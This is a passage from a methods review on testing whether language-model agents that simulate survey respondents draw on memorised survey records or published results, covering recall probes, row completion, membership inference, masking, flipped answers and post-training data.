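So models that had declined every time could still produce estimates, and naming the source made these somewhat more accurate. Doudkin interprets the gain as a sign that weak retrieval may play some part. The gain is far too small for the models to have been reciting a published table, which would bring the error close to zero. The errors also kept the same pattern under both prompts. In one survey, 3.9% of people had been victims of a crime. The estimate was 8.4% with the neutral prompt and even further off, at 10.1%, with the prompt that named the survey.

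Even the small gain may not come from memory of the results. The model can also use a survey's name and wave to work out when the survey took place and who ran it, which could improve an estimate by inference alone. Repeating the probe with the name of a similar survey from the same year that did not include the question could help separate the two explanations. If the error fell by as much, recall of the real results could not be the reason.

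Low error alone is also weak evidence of memorisation. On a list of life events, such as marrying or visiting an emergency room, the three models' neutral estimates missed by only 2.1 to 2.9 points, while the best possible constant guess would have missed by 9.4. But many other sources report how often people marry or go to hospital, so the models could have made accurate estimates without memorising the survey.

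Asking the model where its figures come from doesn't help much either. Doudkin did this in 90 calls, and the reply named the right organisation or survey in 30. For the British cost-of-living question, the models were right 13 times out of 15. For the three questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, they never named it, and 20 of 45 replies credited the Pew Research Center instead. Yet the life-events list, on which the models' estimates were most accurate, came from that study. When a model names a source, it may only be guessing from the style of the question.

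A better approach is to ask for figures that nobody has published. Doudkin used the raw records of the Cooperative Election Study to calculate results for three narrow groups, such as Southern men aged 18 to 29 with no education beyond high school. When two models estimated the life-events percentages for the whole country, their errors were 3.2 and 4.9 points. Their average error for the three groups was 7.5 points, slightly worse than the 7.0 points that repeating the real national figures for every group would have given.

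We would expect this result if the models started from national figures, whether memorised or inferred, and adjusted them badly. It isn't decisive, because Doudkin deliberately chose groups that differed strongly from the country as a whole, and such groups are hard to predict by any method. Also, although no tables of the group figures had been published, anyone could calculate them from the public records. A model is very unlikely, though, to have memorised hundreds of rows and added them up.

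### Asking for published findings

A model may also have memorised a survey's aggregate findings, such as the size of the difference between two groups. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, where models reanalysed the data behind 180 published studies. In a separate test, they gave the model the reference to the paper and the claim, withheld the data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged a study as possibly contaminated if the answer fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the published value.

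Some of those hits will be luck, because published effects cluster at modest sizes and a sensible guess will sometimes be close to the right value. If one guess in ten were that close, the test would flag 18 of 180 studies even if the model had memorised none of them. To estimate the actual rate of lucky hits, a researcher could run the same test on invented claims that match the real ones in topic and style.

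Holtdirk and colleagues report that their results were largely robust to this check, and they found no sign of copying in the models' written reasoning. But like Ludwig and colleagues, they warn that exposure can help a model even without recall, for instance by helping it interpret the claim or write the analysis.

### Completing rows and cells

Testing whether a model recalls percentages doesn't show whether it has memorised individual records, which need a separate test. Bordt and colleagues developed the standard tests in two papers that share a main title. In the header test from *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), a researcher copies the top of the data file into the prompt, cuts it off at a random point in the second, fourth, sixth or eighth row, and asks the model to continue. On every dataset they tried, the model completed either many rows or none.

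Row completion applies the same idea elsewhere in the file. The researcher gives the model several consecutive rows, asks for the next one and counts exact matches. In feature completion, the researcher asks for a single cell from a column whose values are almost all unique. In the first-token test, the model only has to get the beginning of the next row right.

These tests can detect memorisation. Iris, a table of flower measurements used in many statistics courses, is one of the most widely copied datasets. GPT-4 correctly completed 125 of 136 Iris rows, and the older GPT-3.5 correctly completed 35.

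In the second paper, also called *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), models again mostly completed either almost no rows correctly or, on some datasets, more than 90%. The paper warns that this count means little without a measure of how predictable the data are. If nearly everyone in a file has the same values, a model can complete rows it has never seen. Results on the first-token test should therefore be compared with always guessing the most common first token, which is the best a model can do without having seen the data if the rows are in random order.

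A model can predict some values in a survey file without having memorised the file. It can continue the respondent numbers by counting, and if the rows are ordered by region or interview date, it can copy values that neighbouring rows share. The survey weight, which determines how much each person counts in the published percentages, is a good column to test if it has several decimals and differs between people, because a model could not infer a value such as 0.8437 from a respondent's opinions.

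Hod and colleagues ran the header and row-completion tests on survey records. They wanted to use language models to generate realistic artificial data for privacy research, and the results would have been misleading if the models had reproduced real records from memory. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on three sources, each in two versions.

| Source | Records released | Could the models name the dataset from its first rows? | Record memorisation |
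|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey, a very large US government survey | September 2020 | Yes, all three | No evidence |
| Spanish disability survey | April 2022 and April 2024 | Sometimes | No evidence |
| Survey of workplaces in scholarly publishing | December 2019 and April 2024 | No | No evidence |

The American Community Survey is the most informative of the three because its records had been public for years and the models could evidently identify the survey. They could also produce some of the column names, though not in the right order. When asked to continue the file, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced plausible-looking rows with many errors in the columns that vary from person to person. A model can therefore be familiar with a survey without being able to reproduce its records.

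The other results are less surprising, because the 2023 records of the Spanish and workplace surveys came out so late that the models are very unlikely to have been trained on them. Those tests mainly confirm that the method doesn't produce false positives. The American result is not conclusive either, because Hod and colleagues used an excerpt that a government agency had edited and reduced, and a model that had memorised the original file might fail to continue the edited one.

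### Asking for an answer by respondent number

Row completion also requires much more recall than a survey-anchored agent needs to leak an answer, since a row with one wrong code out of 300 counts as a failure. A model might remember only that respondent 412 chose "Not much" when asked about trust in parliament. A narrower test would name the survey, give only her respondent number and ask for that answer. The number is arbitrary, so the model can't infer her answer from it.

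The baseline is 55%, which a model without any records can score by always answering "Not much". If the model has memorised 30% of the records and can retrieve them from the number, it should score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 55% = 68.5%. With 200 respondents, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a difference of 13.5 points would stand out. If the model has memorised only 5% of the records, the expected score is 57.3%, and distinguishing that from 55% would take around 2,000 respondents.

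This test is only a proposal, and its obvious weakness is that a model might be able to find a record from a full history but not from a number. The researcher could try richer prompts, such as the beginning of the row in its original codes, but every extra value also gives the model more to infer the answer from. The researcher would then need to compare the model with a supervised baseline.

### Reciting the questionnaire

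*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested whether models had memorised the survey questions. In the study, 37 models answered a 68-item Lithuanian workplace questionnaire on attitudes to change, engagement and performance. They answered as real employees, given a short profile of each employee but none of that person's answers. A model that had seen the Lithuanian items in training might simply be reproducing what it had read about them.

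In one prompt, the model was given the questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item's wording. In the other, it was given the text of one item and asked for the next. Each reply was scored by edit distance relative to length, where edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the reply into the published item. A score of 0.30 or less counted as recall.

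The highest recall rate was 4.7%, for a Qwen model, and 22 of the 37 models recalled nothing. Some models responded that they did not know. Others invented plausible Lithuanian items, but these had distances of about 0.7 to 0.9 from the real ones. GLM-5.1 started to list items from the English version of the performance questionnaire, so it had been exposed to the instrument in some form, though not in the Lithuanian wording.

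Across the models, the recall rate correlated at −0.04 with how closely the simulated answers resembled the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that verbatim memory of the items did not drive the scores. The low recall rates support that conclusion, but the correlation adds little because recall was zero for most models and below 5% for the rest, leaving almost no variation to relate to the scores.

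Recalling a survey's wording is different from recalling its answers. A model that cannot quote a single item could still have retained the finding that managers report more engagement at work. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge that the models may have been trained on the content in English or in paraphrase.

### Searching the training text

The developers of a few models publish their training text, so researchers can search it for survey data instead of relying on the model's output. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes one search tool that counts how often an exact sequence of words occurs in trillions of tokens.

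A researcher would search the training data separately for the exact wording of the target item, the headline percentage as phrased in the original report, the variable's name in the data file, and a stretch of codes from a few respondents' rows. Finding the item wording shows that the training data included the questionnaire, but only the codes, or text generated from them, would show that it included the respondents' records.

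An exact search misses anything in a different format. "55 per cent", "55%" and "more than half" are different sequences, and a row with semicolons between its codes won't match one with commas. The data may therefore be in the training corpus even if the search doesn't find it. A match shows that the model was exposed to the data, but not that the model retained it.

The counts are more useful when combined with the agents' accuracy. If a model predicts answers better on items whose results appear often in its training text, even after adjusting for how well a supervised baseline predicts the same items, aggregate memorisation is a plausible explanation. But people may also discuss popular survey questions a lot, so the model could have learned about those opinions from text other than the survey results.

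Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training text, so a search cannot confirm that it contains a particular file. Much of that text probably comes from the same public web pages as open collections, so a file found in an open collection has a fair chance of being in it too.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. It usually starts with the probability the model assigns to each token of the text, given the tokens before it. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so a text with unusually high probabilities may have been in the training data. For a survey, the text could be one respondent's row of data or a page of the published results.

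It is hard to tell whether a row's probability is unusually high. A row full of common answers is probable whether or not the model has seen it, while a memorised row of uncommon answers may still look improbable. Some methods correct for this by comparing the probabilities with those from another model. Others look only at the least probable tokens, on the theory that a text the model has seen should contain fewer very improbable ones.

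*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using models whose training data were public. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. One reason is that a large model is trained on most of its text only about once, which leaves a faint signal. Another is that unseen text often overlaps with training text, so the two are hard to separate. This overlap is severe for survey rows, because thousands of respondents give similar strings of codes.

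Duan and colleagues also explain why some earlier results looked better. If the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, a method can do well by detecting the difference in date. A survey researcher would make the same mistake by comparing rows from 2019 with rows from 2026, because the questions, codes and people's opinions may all have changed.

Some agencies release only a random sample of their survey records, which allows a fairer comparison. The released and unreleased rows come from the same year and the same questionnaire, and differ only in whether they could have been in a model's training data. An insider with access to both could test whether the model assigns higher probability to the released rows. If it does, that would be evidence of exposure, but it would not show whether the model can use a row to answer a question about the person.

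### The order of the rows

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that doesn't need unseen rows. It relies on the order of examples in a dataset, which is often arbitrary. A model that wasn't trained on the file should not favour the published order over any other. If it rates that order as more probable, it was probably trained on the file in that order.

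For respondent 412's survey, the steps would be:

1. Remove the respondent numbers, which would reveal the order.
2. Have the model calculate the probability of the rows in their original order.
3. Shuffle the rows 99 times and calculate the probability of each shuffled version.
4. Count how many shuffled versions are at least as probable as the original.

If none of them is, the chance of such a result without exposure is 1 in 100. This guarantee is the test's main advantage over ordinary membership inference. It holds however common or strange the answers are, because every version contains the same rows.

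Oren and colleagues checked the test's power by training models on data that included known test sets. They could detect sets of only 1,000 examples that appeared a few times in the data, even with a fairly small model of 1.4 billion parameters. When they applied the test to five public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination of the benchmarks they examined.

Survey researchers do not seem to have adopted the test, and they would have to adapt it because many survey files are not in arbitrary order. If the rows follow region, interview date or household, a model may rate the original order as more probable because similar respondents are listed together. Shuffling only within small groups, such as people interviewed in the same region on the same day, would reduce the problem. The test also requires the model's probability for text that the researcher supplies, which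 many commercial services do not provide. It would miss a model that had seen the rows in a different order, and it cannot show whether a model has memorised published percentages.

### What does it take to trust a null result?

Almost all the survey tests so far have found no evidence of memorisation. The more likely the tests were to detect memorisation if it existed, the more reassuring these results are.

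A test can miss memorised rows if the sample is too small. If a model can complete a share f of the rows in a file and the researcher tries n random rows, the chance of finding at least one that it can complete is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f at 1%, testing 25 rows gives only a 22% chance, while testing 300 gives 95%. The formula assumes that the prompt always brings out a memorised row. If it works half the time, the researcher needs about twice as many rows for the same chance.

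Researchers also need to test the prompt on data that the model is known to have retained. For row completion, a researcher who gets no rows from a survey file should confirm that the same model still completes Iris with the same prompt format. For published percentages, the researcher could ask for a famous election result in the same words as the survey question. If the model responds that it doesn't recall that either, we can't infer anything from its refusals about the 2022 GSS. This check would be especially worth running on the GSS because Claude Fable 5.2 estimated the survey's percentages so well in Bang and colleagues' comparison.

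Iris is a very easy case, however, because the table is reprinted in thousands of tutorials. A test that detects it may still miss a survey file with five copies on the web. It would be better to test a range of cases, from national election results through well-known poll questions to an obscure table in an old report, and find where recall stops.

With an open model, a researcher can test the probes on survey data the model is known to have seen. The researcher invents a survey of 2,000 people, trains the model further on a file containing one copy of some rows, ten of others and a hundred of the rest, and then runs every probe on it. This shows how many repetitions each probe needs before it detects anything. It also shows whether agents predict the invented respondents' answers better than chance when the model fails to recite their rows, which no recall probe can show on its own. If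 they do, a failed recitation does not rule out leakage. The test will somewhat overstate how well the probes work, because a model retains what it learned last better than something it read once, early in a training run of trillions of tokens.

All these tests also take place outside the prediction task, so even clear evidence of recall would not show that an agent relied on it in its predictions. To find out, a researcher has to change the prediction prompt, for instance by masking the survey's name.

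## Changing the respondent's history to see what the prediction follows

A researcher can test what drives an agent's predictions by altering the respondent's history and seeing whether the answer changes. The prediction should depend on the opinions and circumstances in the history if the agent infers the answer, but on whatever identifies the respondent's record if it looks up a memorised copy.

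The parts of a respondent's history that identify her row are often different from the parts that help predict the held-out answer. Respondent 412's age and job do the most to identify her row but are poor clues to her trust in parliament. The best clue is probably her trust in the courts, which does little to identify her. A researcher can therefore change her answer about the courts while leaving the row recognisable, or change her age and job while leaving that answer alone.

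| Change to the prompt | If the agent infers | If the agent looks up 412's record |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the survey's name, item codes and dates | Little change | Accuracy falls if these details led the model to the file |
| Reword the questions or reorder the history | Little change | Accuracy falls if the match depends on exact text |
| Keep 412's age and job but insert another person's opinions | The prediction follows the new opinions | The prediction stays at 412's recorded answer |
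| Combine several people into one who never existed | The agent predicts as it would for a real person with those answers | No record fits, so the model has to infer |
| Flip a relevant answer | The prediction shifts about as much as it would among real people | No shift, if the other answers still identify her |
| Flip an irrelevant answer | Little change | Accuracy falls if the match needs every answer, otherwise little change |
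| Lengthen the history gradually | Accuracy rises as useful answers arrive | Accuracy jumps once the history fits only one record |

### Hiding the survey's name

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tried the first of these changes on data from the American Trends Panel, a group of Americans the Pew Research Center surveys repeatedly. They used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. In each request, they gave it one or two facts about a randomly chosen panel member, such as whether the person had a savings account, and asked how that person had answered another two-option question. One version of the request named the panel and survey wave and included Pew's item codes. The masked version replaced these with neutral labels but kept the question wording, options, month and year.

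Wu and Xiao scored the probabilities with the Brier score. For one person, this is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. A model that gives 70% to the right answer and 30% to the wrong one scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. Scores range from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 2, for complete confidence in a wrong one. Wu and Xiao then calculated how much an extra fact about the person improved the score, and compared that gain between the masked and named versions.

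For the financial items, the extra fact was whether the person had a savings account, and the targets were whether they had a retirement account and whether they had medical debt. Masking made no clear difference. It changed the average gain by 0.0002, with an interval of −0.0023 to 0.0028.

The workplace item asked whether men and women are good at similar things at work, and the extra fact was whether people described themselves as having traditional values. This fact made predictions worse even when the survey was named, because the model gave it too much weight. Masking the survey increased the harm by 0.0474 (interval 0.0359 to 0.0581). In a third comparison, on race relations, the direction of masking's effect depended on which of the model's repeated outputs Wu and Xiao used.

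The workplace result could mean that the survey's name helped the model recall published results. If so, the recall was poor, because the model predicted that 16% of men with traditional values would see the sexes as similar at work, while the real figure was 56%. The name may instead have given the model more information about who was answering. Record memorisation cannot explain the result, because one or two facts do not identify anyone and the model made the same prediction for every panel member with the same facts.

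Wu and Xiao caution that they tested only the effect of explicit labels, because the wording and dates remained recognisable. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) similarly warns that masking in financial forecasting removes some retrieval cues but leaves subtler ones. A survey as widely quoted as the GSS would be hard to disguise without rewriting its questions.

Even a clear drop in accuracy after masking would not prove memorisation, because the hidden details may help with inference. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models forecast credit-rating downgrades from company conference calls held after the models' training cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Masking names and numbers still weakened the forecasts. A plan to lay off 10,000 people is a bad sign at a failing retailer but may be a good one at a profitable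 technology company. Hiding the date from respondent 412's record also removes useful information, because the answer "with some difficulty" suggests something different in a boom than in a recession.

Wu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop on material newer than the model. If masking lowers an agent's accuracy by four points on the 2019 survey and by three on a survey from after the cutoff, memorisation explains at most about one point of the four-point drop.

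### New words and a new order

Rewording the history can also help detect memorisation, because a model that stored a file as text may not recall it when the wording changes. The best evidence comes from ordinary data tables. In *Elephants Never Forget*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted one column of a table from the others after seeing 20 solved examples. The researchers then altered digits that did not matter to the prediction, renamed columns and replaced codes with words. Accuracy fell by an average of 6 points on tables the models had memorised, but not on tables they had never seen.

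A survey researcher would look for the same contrast, with a loss on a public survey but none on a private one. Without the private survey, a loss on the public one would be hard to interpret, because paraphrasing can change what a question means. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested a drastic form of rewording by having models answer their Lithuanian questionnaire in English as well. The answers moved by an average of 0.26 points on the rating scale, and the two versions correlated at 0.889. So models can give similar, though not identical, answers without the original words.

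The order of a prompt can also affect predictions for reasons unrelated to memory. In a pilot with 256 respondents, *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) reversed the labels of the answer options, and the predicted distributions shifted for both methods it tested. Wu and Xiao had Jev fill in two missing answers in one order and then the other. Changing the order moved 8.8% of the probability to different combinations of answers in one case and 11.9% in another.

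To test for lookup, a researcher could compare the data file's column order with several random orders. General sensitivity to order would affect all of them, but a model that had memorised respondent 412's row as a sequence should do best with the original. The researcher would still need to check this result on new respondents, because the file often follows interview order and people's earlier answers can influence their later ones.

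### One person's profile with another's answers

Suppose respondent 413 has a great deal of trust in the courts, the police and parliament. The researcher keeps 412's age and job in the prompt but replaces 412's opinions of the courts and police with 413's. An agent that infers should now predict "A great deal" for parliament, while an agent that recognises 412 should still answer "Not much". The researcher can repeat this with many pairs whose recorded answers differ and count how often the agent gives each person's answer.

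In the closest published test, *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) kept respondents' opinions in the prompt and swapped or removed their demographic profiles, to test whether researchers need to give a model demographic records at all. They used 1,000 respondents and 63 target items from a public Pew survey on economic inequality. Each prompt contained eight of a person's answers, along with that person's own 15-field demographic profile, a randomly chosen person's profile, or no profile. Earlier studies had swapped single fields, but Wang and colleagues knew of none that had replaced a respondent's whole record.

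Their results give some indirect evidence against lookup. The eight answers alone singled out 18% of respondents in the public file, while the full profile singled out 95%. If the models had memorised that file and could search it, adding people's own profiles should have made individual predictions much more accurate. The median of eleven open models improved its Brier score by only 3%, and a supervised baseline given the same information improved almost as much. Two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra, gained about twice as much as the median open model, still far less than successful lookup would produce. However, the models may have memorised the coded file but been unable to retrieve it from a history written in words.

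When the prompt gave a respondent someone else's profile, the predicted differences between groups mostly followed that profile. In the real survey, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to hold investments outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The median model's predictions for these two income groups differed by 51 points when Wang and colleagues grouped respondents by the income in the prompt, but by 2 points when they grouped them by actual income.

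If the models had used the eight answers to find people's records, their predictions would have followed the actual incomes. But eight answers identify too few people for this result to rule out lookup. The result also shows that an agent can use the information in its prompt and still infer badly, by treating people as typical of their income group.

### Respondents who never existed

A composite respondent combines answers from several real people, so no row in the file matches it. But nobody knows how such a person would have answered the target item.

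One solution is to change only the details that identify someone, for example by making respondent 412 a 57-year-old library assistant and leaving her opinions alone. The change should barely affect her trust in parliament, so her recorded answer remains a reasonable standard. An agent that had been reciting memorised answers would become less accurate if the new details stopped it from retrieving them, while an agent that only infers should lose almost no accuracy. Because the changed details may help predict the answer a little, the researcher can give the same altered histories to a supervised baseline and subtract its drop in accuracy from the agent's.

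*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) uses a similar method on documents. It swaps names of the same kind between texts so that a model cannot connect the texts with real events from its training data. Swapping preserves more of the text than summarising does.

No published study seems to have tested survey-anchored agents on composite respondents or histories with a single flipped answer. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) notes more generally that existing methods do not specify how a person's particular answers shape a prediction.

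### Flipping one answer

To flip a relevant answer, the researcher changes respondent 412's trust in the courts from "A fair amount" to "None at all" and leaves everything else the same. The researcher then measures how much this raises the predicted probability that she also has no trust at all in parliament.

The figures below are invented. For the agents, they are averages over many respondents who, like 412, actually answered "Not much" about parliament.

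| | Chance of "None at all" before the flip | After the flip | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people with similar histories | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Agent that infers accurately | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Agent that infers but exaggerates | 5% | 65% | 60 points |
| Agent that always returns the recorded answer | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Agent that returns the recorded answer for half the people and exaggerates for the rest | 2.5% | 32.5% | 30 points |

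The mixed agent in the last row is harder to spot than the agent that always returns the recorded answer, because its average shift is exactly that of the real people. If a share m of predictions comes from lookup and the rest come from inference and shift by s on average, the overall average shift is (1 − m) × s, so a researcher who doesn't know s cannot work out m. Checking each person's prediction separately helps, since half of the mixed agent's predictions would not move and the other half would move by about 60 points. However, some predictions may not move for another reason, such as strong evidence elsewhere in the history.

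Exaggeration on this scale is realistic. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from the attributes of real people in the European Social Survey. Relative to the total variation in the real people's answers, those attributes accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the two models' answers as in the people's own. In Wu and Xiao's workplace example, men with and without traditional values differed by 22 points in the survey but by 65 points in the model's predictions.

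Models can also underestimate an association. Wu and Xiao measured associations with odds ratios, where 1 means that two answers are unrelated. For two questions about whether race relations and public education would improve by 2050, the odds ratio was 7.5 among real people but only 2.6 in the model. Lookup cannot be the reason, since the prompts could not identify anyone. A smaller shift than expected is therefore weak evidence of lookup unless the agent's predictions shift by the expected amount for respondents it cannot have memorised.

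After the flip, respondent 412 should be compared with real people who distrust the courts but otherwise resemble her, because the rest of her history also matters. She still trusts the police a fair amount, for example, which suggests at least some trust in institutions. A supervised baseline can estimate how such people would answer. Flipping the answer is a more informative test than deleting it, because agents can switch to other clues when an answer is missing. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the attribute that most influenced the models' answers, the second most influential attribute took its place for 13 of 15 questions.

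A flip may create an implausible respondent. Few people trust the police a fair amount and the courts not at all, so an agent might reasonably treat the odd answer as a mistake and ignore it, and its unchanged prediction would look like lookup. The researcher can reduce this problem by making a smaller change, from "A fair amount" to "Not much", and using only combinations that some real respondents gave. The expected shift in the prediction will also be smaller, so the test will need more people.

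The second flip should be of an answer unrelated to the target, such as whether 412 owns a bicycle. Lookup might need an exact match. If so, changing any answer would stop the agent from finding the record, and it would lose the out-of-character answers that it had been getting right. Language models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the researcher should run the unaltered prompt several times to see how often that happens, and look for a larger change after the flip.

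### Lengthening the history

Instead of changing the history, a researcher can add to it gradually and plot the agent's accuracy. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, did this with the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has followed people since 1984. They built agents for 500 participants and tested them on 183 held-out questions. Each history began with 38 demographic answers and grew in four steps of 182 answers each. For one of the three models, Qwen 3, with the answers in question-and-answer form and no extended reasoning, the results were:

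| Answers in the history | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 70.6% | 0.27 |
| 220 | 70.6% | 0.25 |
| 402 | 73.2% | 0.35 |
| 584 | 75.4% | 0.43 |
| 766 | 76.2% | 0.50 |

Accuracy here includes partial credit for near misses on scales. The same model scored 65% to 66% with no personal information. Averaged over all three models and every prompt format, accuracy rose by 5.2 points from the shortest history to the longest. The first added batch did not raise accuracy, the next two together raised it by 4.3 points, and the last raised it by about one.

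Lookup should not produce this pattern, because thirty-eight demographic answers probably single out almost everyone in the sample. A model that had memorised the file could have found people's records from the start, and later answers would have added little. Lookup was also unlikely because the panel releases its records only under contract, and Kinzinger and Hartmann ran the models on their own hardware to comply.

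However, the curve cannot distinguish inference from prompt leakage. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicates but split the remaining questions at random, so a longer history was more likely to include a question closely related to each target question. They started with the questions on which people's answers varied most, but adding questions in random order gave much the same curve. The gain seems to come from the number of answers rather than a few especially revealing ones.

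A smooth rise in average accuracy could also hide lookup. If one person becomes identifiable after 10 answers and another after 30, the model's accuracy might jump at a different point for each person while the average rises steadily. Adding only a few answers at a time and plotting each person's curve separately would make such jumps easier to see.

A curve that flattens early is just as ambiguous. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, probably because people reveal the same things about themselves repeatedly over two hours. Lookup could produce a similarly small drop if the agent needed only enough text to recognise the person, but these participants' answers were private, so the model had no records to find. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy even less, to 68.7%, so the agents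 did not depend much on people's exact words.

An accuracy curve is therefore most useful when compared with another. If agents need far fewer answers to reach their best accuracy on a public survey than on a similar private one, and a supervised baseline shows no such difference, lookup is a plausible explanation.

### Published percentages survive most changes

Aggregate memorisation is harder to detect with these tests, because published results describe groups rather than individual respondents. A model that has memorised the share of 58-year-olds with little trust in parliament can use it for a composite 58-year-old as easily as for respondent 412. Memorised results can also help a model pass the flipped-answer test. If a report stated that people who distrust the courts usually distrust parliament too, a model that remembered this would shift its prediction in the right direction when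 the answer about the courts was flipped.

Masking and rewording might make it harder for the model to recall the published figures, but the topic of the question may be enough for it to recall them. A researcher could instead flip an answer whose relationship with the target answer nobody has published. If the prediction still shifts by about the right amount, the model cannot have taken that relationship from a published table, though it may have learned it from the survey's individual records.

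## Testing on answers collected or released after training

A model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had released when its training ended. If a respondent answers a new questionnaire after that point and an agent predicts her answers well, the predictions must come from her history, general knowledge or a leak in the prompt. Unlike altered histories, new answers therefore guard against both memorised records and memorised percentages.

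The no-leakage condition of Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan shows why this works. In a simplified form, let e_test be the share of test answers that were in the training data, and e_use the same share for the answers the agent will predict in practice. Let A₁ be the agent's accuracy with exposure and A₀ its accuracy without. If the two sets of answers are otherwise equally hard to predict, then

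accuracy in the test − accuracy in use = (e_test − e_use) × (A₁ − A₀).

The test is fair if either factor is zero. Suppose the training data included 60% of the test answers but none of the answers the agent will face in use, and exposure adds five points of accuracy. The test then overstates the agent's accuracy by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. Researchers use recall probes to look for signs that A₁ is higher than A₀. With new answers, e_test and e_use are both zero, so researchers don't need to know what the model has memorised.

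### What exactly is new?

"New data" can mean several things, and they don't all rule out the same kind of memorisation.

| What is new | Example | Memorisation ruled out | What could still help the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | New respondents answer the 2019 questionnaire | Records | The 2019 percentages |
| The question | 412 answers something no survey has asked before | Records and percentages for that question | Published results on similar questions |
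| The wave | The survey returns in 2027 with the same questions | The 2027 records and percentages | The 2019 percentages, and 412's own 2019 answers if the survey interviews her again |
| The release | Interviews take place in 2024, but all results come out in 2026 | Records and percentages, for models trained before 2026 | Results of earlier waves |
| The whole survey | New people answer new questions | Records and percentages | General knowledge of the topic |

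Park and colleagues' privately collected answers to GSS questions belong in the first row. None of the rows rules out prompt leakage.

Testing on a new survey wave only partly protects against memorisation, because opinions on many subjects change slowly. A model that has memorised the 2019 percentages already has a good estimate for 2027. If the survey follows the same people and has released their earlier records, the model might also have memorised a particular respondent's previous answers.

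Release dates can also help to separate the two kinds of memorisation. Many surveys publish headline percentages months before the individual records. A model whose training ended between the two dates could have memorised the percentages but not the records, so any benefit it gets from exposure to that survey must come from the aggregate figures.

Some researchers choose a recent wave of a public survey instead of an unreleased one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used GSS waves from 2016 to 2024 and write that recent waves "partially mitigate" contamination compared with decades-old waves. That seems fair, since journalists and academics have had less time to write about the recent ones. But most of the waves they used were public well before the models' training ended. Llama 3.3, one of the four models, has a stated training cutoff of December 2023, so only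 the 2024 interviews were clearly new to it.

Exposure doesn't seem to have helped the models much here. Given a person's demographics, none of the four predicted GSS answers more accurately than a table of the most common answers among people with the same demographics. A model that could retrieve individual records should have done better.

### When did training end?

A test on new data depends on knowing when the model's training data ends. Developers usually state a single training cutoff, but a later round of training can add newer material, and a provider can update a model without changing its name. Training data also contains less about the months just before the cutoff, because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards.

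Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable, because the reply is a prediction from training text that contains little about the final months. When Bang and colleagues asked, the GPT models gave dates from June 2024 to August 2025 and the Claude models gave June 2026. The polls in their test began on 1 October 2026, which leaves a three-month margin if the latest of those dates is right.

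It is safer to use a fixed version of the model, record the date of every run and leave a margin of several months after the stated cutoff. The researcher can also test the cutoff by asking the model about dated events, such as election results, month by month. If the model can recall events from after the stated cutoff, the cutoff is wrong. A failure to recall them doesn't confirm the cutoff, since the model may have been trained on the news without retaining it.

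Testing on answers collected or released after training doesn't rule out leakage if the model can search the web. Bang and colleagues told their models not to search and also disabled all tools, which is safer than relying on the instruction alone.

### How many respondents is a model worth?

Bang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of old and new polls here, using the measure of a model's "worth" in respondents. To see how it works, take a question that 60% of the public would answer "yes". Polling one random person gives an estimate of either 100% or 0%, which is usually far off. The expected squared error of that one-person poll, summed over the answer options, is

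V = Σ θ(1 − θ) = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48,

where θ is the true share choosing each option. Polling n people reduces the error to V/n. If G is the model's own squared error, averaged over many questions, then the model is as accurate as r people when G = V/r, so

r = V/G.

On a question where answers split 60/40, a model worth r respondents would typically be off by √(0.24/r) in each answer's share. That is 10.2 percentage points for a model worth 23 respondents and 2.6 points for one worth 345.

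The study tested sixteen models from six developers. Each received a description of a population, a question and its answer options, and estimated the percentage choosing each option. There were 961 older questions from seven survey programmes, all public before the models' training ended, and 250 questions from polls that nine pollsters ran in nine countries between 1 October and 6 November 2026. These are the results for three of the strongest models:

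| Questions | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2's typical error on a 60/40 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 21 | 345 | 91 | 56 | 2.6 points |
| OpinionQA (American polls) | 160 | 79 | 40 | 38 | 5.5 points |
| European Social Survey | 160 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 7.3 points |
| ISSP (international) | 160 | 27 | 19 | 25 | 9.4 points |
| Afrobarometer | 160 | 17 | 13 | 16 | 11.9 points |
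| Latinobarómetro | 160 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 11.9 points |
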